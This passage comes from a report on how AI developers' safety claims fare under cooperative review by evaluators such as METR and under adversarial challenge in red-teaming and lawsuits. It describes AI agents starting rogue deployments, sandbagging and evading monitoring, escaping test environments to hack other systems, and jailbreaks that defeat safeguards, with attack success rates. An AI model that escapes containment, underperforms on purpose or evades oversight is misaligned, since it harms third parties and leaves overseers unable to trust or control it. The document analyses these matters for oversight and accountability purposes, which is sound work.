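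In a lawsuit, the other side's expert would have had access to the same documents, even if a protective order kept them from the public. Here, no second reader could say whether METR had misjudged the documents. The METR team wasn't unanimous, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so another expert might well have reached a different conclusion.

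### Was it "not yet by a factor of 2"?

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this claim because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further improvement.

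According to Brinsa, the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

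The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra explains it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public report would have learned that Anthropic was below the threshold, but not how narrowly.

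No available measurement is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is read as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is between 37% and 56%, depending on where the distribution is centred. Even this range is too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also uses a slightly different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy.

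In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's own reading of METR's evidence is that it already had.

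The claim that the risk was low therefore held up under review. The claim about the threshold also held up, but with serious doubt. These results are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects real danger. The threshold claim was easier to check, and private evidence made the most difference there. Without METR's access, the public would still have had only the August wording.

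### What happened when METR reviewed four companies at once?

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and supervised the models.

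METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down in the coming months. This finding is less reassuring than any of METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports. METR made the claim itself, with no draft conclusion from the companies to accept or reject.

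The companies also had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only small corrections and additions. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the other concessions the evaluators made:

- Any company could leave, without anyone announcing it, at any time before it approved the use of its private information.
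- Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

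The right to leave silently could do the most damage in future rounds. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. The report would cover eight companies, one with a serious problem, so the rate would appear to be 13% instead of 30%. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning about silence doesn't help here, because readers can't infer anything from a company's absence if they don't know it took part.

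Leaving out claims that one can't defend is normally good practice, but it is unclear whether METR would have been equally strict with a weak claim that flattered a company. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with these companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to dispute. It still stood by its conclusions.

An opponent has no relationship with the company to protect, but without a court order would not have got access to the internal models or the private answers. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were not invited to look inside the company, and they could not establish what it had used the document for.

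### Why do developers keep evidence confidential?

Anthropic gives two main reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help people misuse its models, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how it trains them and how much computing power it uses. In October 2025, METR agreed with both reasons. Anthropic had removed fairly small amounts of technical detail from its sabotage report and marked each gap, and METR judged that publishing the missing parts would have done little for transparency or safety, or would even have been harmful. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some of the evidence it had withheld.

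The November 2026 redactions are harder to assess because they were much larger. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing the details could make matters worse if AI research is already accelerating dangerously.

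But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about the subject of the review, since good evidence that AI speeds up research will often reveal how it does so. The argument also serves the interests of a company with competitors. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

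Confidentiality is easier to accept when whoever sees the secret evidence is clearly independent. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also place evaluators inside the company, with each side expecting to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

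Payment is only part of the problem, because Anthropic can choose its evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. The makers of the Grenfell materials could do the same, but EDF and Areva could not. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't do this kind of work without the company's consent.

### What have government testers found?

Government testers don't rely on developers for money but have often relied on them for access. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release.

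In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its full release. They focused on the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In one set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model the American testers tried solved 35%. The institutes also got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts, and noted that other models had similar weaknesses.

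Neither institute used these measurements to judge a model safe or unsafe. The British institute has said that it is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and staff, and they published them only after the models were on sale. The finding that testers could usually defeat the safeguards was useful to customers, but it came too late for them to object to the release.

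Government testing has been most clearly useful when it found something a company could fix. In 2025, American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. It had good reason to cooperate, since the flaws threatened its own customers and cost little to repair. The case doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a finding that it should delay a profitable model for six months.

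More companies have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and others did so in 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A pledge to work with a reviewer leaves open what the reviewer may see and what happens if the findings are unfavorable.

### The European Union's year of persuasion

Reviewers in the European Union have legal backing. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

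That chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer must decide in advance which levels of severe risk it will accept, assess its model against them, and send the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, a report that justifies releasing the model. The developer normally needs an independent outside evaluation too, unless the model is similar enough to another that has already proved safe, or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

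For the first year, the AI Office couldn't fine anyone under these rules. It said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. This resembles the flexible enforcement in Scholz's model, except that the developers knew the date on which leniency could end. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

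A company that expected those powers had a reason to be candid during the first year, since the AI Office could remember who had been evasive. It also had a reason not to write down anything that might be used against it in the second year. Neither the theory nor the public record shows which motive was stronger. Developers send their reports to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code requires them to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a severe risk.

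ONR publishes its assessments, so anyone can trace how the EPR's claim changed between 2009 and 2012, but only the AI Office and the companies can trace a claim made under the Code. If the Office persuaded a developer to narrow a safety claim or postpone a release during that first year, the public may never find out.

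## How have AI safety claims fared against opponents?

Opponents usually have to start with what a company has published, while METR and the AI Office see evidence that developers share in confidence. A court may later order the company to hand over more. Six outside reviewers who tried to defeat a Google DeepMind safety case concluded that its tests only weakly supported its broader claims. By late 2025, British government testers had got past the safeguards of every AI system they had tried, but the strongest safeguards took them much longer. Lawsuits have produced sworn testimony about safety reviews at OpenAI, but the best-known case ended because the plaintiff had sued too late, and several others were settled privately, so no court decided in those cases whether an AI product was safe.

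### An attack on DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that, to do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and what circumstances it is in. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done badly on tests of both, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one.

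The six reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson had suggested. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but had no other part in the review.

#### What was the claim?

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the main claim was too vague to review as written because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

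DeepMind limited the safety case to "internal deployment", but didn't explain whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with extra tools and long-term memory.

Another problem was how long the claim would stay true. Developers keep trying to improve models' situational awareness because it makes AI products more useful, and each improvement weakens an argument that relies on the model lacking it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

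#### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind assumed that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. It inferred the same about a model under similar oversight. Reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two clear ones.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change even without anyone trying to hide it.

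The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's update did cross the threshold, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. DeepMind could reply that it meant sabotage and that these were accidents, but it would then have to explain why oversight that missed a careless change would reliably catch a deliberate one.

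The counter-examples contradict one premise of DeepMind's argument, which weakens the support for its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been unable to cause severe harm, for reasons DeepMind didn't give.

#### How much did the tests show?

The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

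Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, then a failure lowers the chance that the model has it from 50% to 5%. But if the tests are so unlike real work that a model with the ability would fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 34%. These numbers are invented, and the reviewers gave none of their own because they thought any estimate would be too subjective.

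They then built three counter-cases. In one, they argued that DeepMind relied too much on its tests. The tests measured behaviour on particular tasks, but DeepMind claimed that the model lacked a dangerous ability altogether. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose.

Later evidence on sandbagging is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts of the institute's own tests, which found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. If the search would have caught every instance, the rule of three puts the true rate of such reasoning below about one in 900. But a model might sandbag without writing down its intention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a newer model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to. The finding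 makes a poor test score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't show that models sandbag by choice, because OpenAI based it largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

A second counter-case attacked DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had compared its models to employees without describing in practical terms how people would supervise the models. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically check, and copies of a model may all make the same mistake.

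The remaining counterargument was that testing a product is not enough when failure could be severe. Aircraft and nuclear regulators also examine how a company designs, checks and manages its products. In the dosing example, a hospital would want to know who investigates a reported overdose and whether that person can switch the system off.

#### Was the review fair?

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model. If DeepMind wrote it only as research, that standard was too strict. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, listing some of its own defeaters and publishing its tests, and they blamed the safety case's gaps on the state of the field.

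Because the reviewers worked at a distance from the company, they spent time working out how the model might cause harm and how Google might use it, although DeepMind may already have had better analyses of both. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. METR had closer contact in its invited reviews.

The reviewers also had no power over the result, so DeepMind could keep relying on the broad claim. They worried that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, which would leave outside experts with much less to challenge.

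### How long do safeguards hold?

Safeguard claims are easier to attack than inability claims, because a tester can try to get past the safeguards. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so a claim that safeguards can't be beaten would have failed for each one. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

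A claim that safeguards are hard to defeat would sometimes have held up better. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one's, about 40 times as long. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

This comparison involved only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Some other recent systems could still be broken by basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a system that resisted requests about biology was often much weaker on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thought the effort a company put into its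 defences mattered more.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it without spending seven hours finding it.

Defences are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't repair a copy on somebody else's computer. In October 2026, the institute reported on a different protection for open-weight models of proteins, removing dangerous material from the training data. It worked, but further training could undo it.

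A jailbreak refutes the claim that safeguards will hold, but it doesn't prove that anybody could use the answers to cause harm. The answers may be wrong, or too technical for a novice to use.

#### What have testers found since?

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not defeat those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because all four models faced identical conditions, this is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had stronger safeguards, though weaker evidence that a determined attacker with more money would fail.

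Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a failure rate for each model. By November 2026, the company, which runs public red-teaming competitions, had tested how well 54 models resisted requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%.

Attackers can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once above those rates. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse similar ones. The company may also suspend the attacker's account. Even so, customers need to know how many attempts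 a figure refers to before relying on it.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted malicious instructions in material it reads, such as a web page, 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for the previous model. Failures therefore became about 18 times rarer. Even at the new rate, an agent that faced 1,000 independent attacks would have an 88% chance of failing at least once.

OpenAI's claim that the new model is "significantly more robust" than its predecessors is much easier to defend than a claim that nobody can get past its safeguards. Six days after publishing the system card, the company also updated the section on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) to caution that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. NASA had drawn a similar conclusion about Toyota's software.

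#### How hostile is a government red team?

AISI attacks safeguards, but often with the developer's help. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately.

A criminal would have none of this help, so the institute's results may understate how hard a real attack would be. California's voting machine manufacturers made the same objection to tests that used their source code. But thousands of attackers with months to try might find something that a small team missed. Helping the testers also lets a company fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, which is the main purpose of the collaboration.

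### When does a jailbreak count?

Developers and their opponents sometimes agree about what a model did but disagree about whether that refutes a safety claim. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have defeated the safeguards shortly after the launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

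A second report had much larger consequences. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The concern came from an Amazon report in which Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic spent two weeks investigating. According to The Decoder, many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model they tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic called it an edge case and trained a new safeguard that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The company also said that a model nobody can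 jailbreak is "probably impossible".

The report therefore showed that somebody had got past a safeguard, but gave little reason to think that attackers had gained a new ability. If the investigation was right, the government withdrew a product worldwide for more than two weeks over a fault that added little danger. The government couldn't have known that on the first day, and waiting could have been harmful if the fault had been serious.

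Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it scores 0 whatever the other answers are. A model that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today would score 0 because every security scanner can find it.

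This scale makes safeguard claims more informative because it separates trivial lapses from serious ones. It also makes the claims easier to defend. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a later model, which could be true even if it had found many less severe ones. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to score them low, just as Pieces could have improved its error rate by calling severe errors moderate. Anthropic's draft limits this slightly, because reviewers can raise a score above the formula's result but can't lower it below that result.

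In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the one security experts use for software flaws. A shared scale would also help opponents if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

### What did *Musk v. Altman* reveal?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started a rival company, xAI. In 2024, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by pursuing profit. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

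Musk's lawyers raised the safety of OpenAI's models because they wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, though safety was not the main issue in the case. Their best witness on this was Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified by video. OpenAI has an internal board that reviews new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model could skip this review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

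According to AI Directory, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, whose account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway.

If Murati's testimony is accurate, a claim that this model went through the review would be true. But the review took place because one executive doubted another and checked. That would matter to anyone relying on OpenAI's general claim to review its models, and an outside reviewer who saw only the completed paperwork would probably miss it.

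Her testimony is evidence rather than a finding, and she had fallen out with Altman, telling the court that he had undermined her. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, two of the board members who had briefly dismissed him in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal.

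Cross-examination also helped OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got another witness, Rosie Campbell, to accept that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That comparison doesn't show that either company's approach is good enough.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its mission (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She told the court that so much evidence supported it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

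The verdict has no bearing on whether Murati or Altman was right about the safety board. Her account became public because a billionaire competitor could afford to take the case to trial. A plaintiff with less money might have settled before she testified, or never sued.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have sued developers over claims that affect the public more directly. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had offered it to children as suitable for them, although its design made it dangerous. The company denied responsibility.

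In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the product was unsafe. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms.

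The change to the product may have protected more children than a verdict would have. But the settlement left unresolved whether the original design had contributed to a death. Any internal documents that Garcia's lawyers obtained in discovery but never filed with the court may stay private.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release the model sooner. The first allegation challenges a safeguard claim and the second challenges a process claim, so they require different evidence. The parents found their son's conversations themselves, but only OpenAI has the full records of its testing.

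OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its protections. Both accounts of the conversations could be partly right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in another.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. OpenAI thus narrowed its claim about the safeguards before any court had examined it. This weakness matters because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, and single-question tests would not reveal it.

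### Can a developer's warnings be used against it?

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court to stop them from developing more advanced models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits begin by agreeing with the companies that AI could be catastrophic.

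The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. That same week, Anthropic had told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs argue that companies that believe this and have no reliable way to control their systems are breaking California's law against unfair business practices.

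Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and the companies would find it awkward to argue that their executives were wrong about the danger. But a warning about future AI isn't an admission that a present model is unsafe. Anthropic can consistently believe both that AI has a 25% chance of going very badly and that Claude Opus 4.6 adds very little to that risk. Altman spoke years before ChatGPT existed. Companies that sell shares also have to warn investors about serious risks, even unlikely ones.

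The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that the companies can't control what they are building now. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also list later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. OpenAI's system card supports part of this account. It mentions a "Hugging Face incident", apparently the same event, and describes stricter controls that OpenAI introduced afterwards. OpenAI could cite those controls to show that it learns from its failures, but the plaintiffs could still use the incident to argue that it discovers them too late.

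No court has yet tested the allegations. The companies may first argue that the plaintiffs have no right to sue, since a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Before this complaint, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anybody could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

If the case gets past those objections, discovery could matter more than the quotations. The plaintiffs could ask for the companies' private risk estimates and compare them with their public ones, as METR did with Anthropic's threshold. Executives might also respond by giving fewer public warnings, which would make the companies harder to sue and leave everyone else knowing less about what the executives expect.

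### A possible European investigation

The European Commission can investigate AI companies without waiting for an injured plaintiff. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models.

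A formal investigation would change the Commission's role from helping developers comply to building a case against them, using the powers to demand information and impose fines that it gained in August. Opening one would not mean that the Commission had found either company in breach of the law. The companies may have a defence even if their precautions were inadequate. The Next Web reported in October that, according to some lawyers, the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

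## Which kinds of AI safety claim would survive each procedure?

Few AI safety claims have been through both cooperative review and adversarial contest, so any forecast of how each kind would fare is a judgement based on a handful of cases. Measured results seem most likely to survive both. Claims that a model cannot do something tend to narrow to what the developer tested. Overall risk judgements may survive a lawsuit, mainly because they are too vague to refute.

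The forecasts below assume that the cooperative reviewer has good access and can refuse the claim. They also assume that the opponent has discovery, an expert and enough money, but bears the burden of proof, as in an American civil suit.

| Kind of claim | Cooperative review | Contest | Direct AI evidence | Analogy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Unchanged, once the developer states the conditions | Unchanged if the records support it, otherwise withdrawn | IntelliVision, Workado, DeepMind's tests | Grenfell fire tests | High |
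| Rate | Narrowed to what the sample supports | Narrowed or withdrawn, unless the sample is large and the definition of failure is clear | Pieces | EPR reliability figures | Medium |
| Inability | Narrowed to a version and a period; sometimes unchanged | Narrowed to the tasks tested | DeepMind's safety case, Claude Opus 4 | None close | Medium |
| Safeguard | Narrowed to the effort an attack needs | "Nobody can get past it" withdrawn; a dated claim about effort unchanged | UK AISI's jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5 | California's voting machines | High for the first, medium for the second |
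| Process | Usually unchanged | Depends on the developer's internal records | METR's checklist, Murati's testimony | New York's DNA program, Boeing 737 MAX | Medium |
| Overall risk judgement | Usually unchanged or reworded | Usually unchanged, for lack of anything definite to refute | METR's reviews of Anthropic | None close | Medium for review, low for contest |

Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters helps to explain the pattern. They wrote it for arguments that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks, and its questions cover faulty reasoning, future changes, gaps in coverage and the biases of the people making the argument. One question is whether a key term keeps its meaning throughout, since "uplift" might have a broader meaning in the conclusion than in the tests. Another is whether the developer chose an unusually hard test that the model was bound to fail.

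A report of one test result includes no forecast, so doubts about future attackers can't undermine it. A claim that the total risk is acceptable is open to every question on the list. But in court an opponent may have to prove a claim false, which is harder than raising a doubt about it.

### Measured results

Suppose the dosing company reports that its system agreed with a panel of pharmacists on 1,960 of 2,000 test prescriptions. A cooperative reviewer would ask the company which version it tested, who chose the prescriptions and whether it ran the test more than once. An opponent would compare the published figure with the company's logs and look for unreported runs. If the company has disclosed all this accurately, the opponent will find little to attack.

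Measured results are also easy to refute when they are false. Independent tests undermined Workado's 98% accuracy figure, and anyone could compare IntelliVision's accuracy claim with a public ranking. Readers also need to know the test conditions. The result of Celotex's fire test was worthless to anyone who didn't know about the added boards.

Stating the conditions may not be enough when the result is a comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on its stealth tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists among its defeaters the objection that the human scores were noisy and that the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. The claim that people did better could fail even if the model's scores were accurate. A reviewer should therefore ask how many people took the test, how skilled they were and how hard they tried.

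### Rates

A rate claim needs a large enough sample and a definition of failure that both sides accept. In a cooperative review, they can agree on the sample size and the definition before testing starts. The regulator and the dosing company might agree that any dose above twice the recommended maximum is dangerous, then check 6,000 prescriptions. If none is dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous doses is below one in 2,000.

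An opponent usually gets involved after the company has published its figure. The patient's expert would look for dangerous doses that the company classified as minor, and for types of patients missing from the sample.

A claim that a system is safer than people requires much more evidence. If doctors give a dangerous dose once in 1,000 prescriptions and the system does so once in 2,000, the company would need about 47,000 prescriptions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups of patients would also have to be similar, because doctors may handle the difficult cases themselves.

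Sometimes it isn't clear what the rate counts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a trial in which a team drew up a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The team's main claim included a target of one in 10,000, but the team noted in its list of defeaters that nobody had derived the number or assessed how confident to be in it.

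If a risk target of one in 10,000 means one harmful change per 10,000 changes to the code, 30,000 harmless changes would support it. If it means a one in 10,000 chance of harm in each three-month period, which is how long RobotCorp's safety case was to last, testing it to the same standard would take 7,500 years. A reviewer could accept the first claim on test evidence but would need another kind of argument for the second.

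The closest AI example, Texas's dispute with Pieces, only partly fits the forecast because Texas did not make the company withdraw its hallucination rate. An unsupported rate can survive if the dispute ends before anyone counts the failures. The EPR reactor fits better because HSE's objections led EDF and Areva to replace a failure rate they couldn't demonstrate with one they could test.

### Inability

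In *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard argument that an AI system can't cause a disaster has five parts:

1. A red team works out how the system, or someone using it, could cause one.
2. The red team designs simpler "proxy" tasks that any system capable of the disaster should be able to do.
3. The system fails these tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training reliably brings out whatever abilities the system has.
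5. The system stays incapable for as long as people rely on the argument.

An opponent needs to cast serious doubt on only one of these. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case challenged several, and found that the tests only weakly supported any claim beyond the tested tasks.

The fifth part is a forecast, and it gets harder to defend as models improve. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests won't have the dangerous ability either. This assumption is reasonable if progress is steady and the threshold is cautious. A cooperative reviewer could ask DeepMind to justify both conditions or to set an expiry date. An opponent would look for a model that improved faster than expected.

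RobotCorp's team limited its safety case to three months and required fresh checks before a new version of the model could change any code. The team had first tried to reuse DeepMind's argument, but the outside reviewers had interpreted "severe harm" as losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A model could therefore satisfy DeepMind's claim and still cause 100 times the damage RobotCorp would tolerate.

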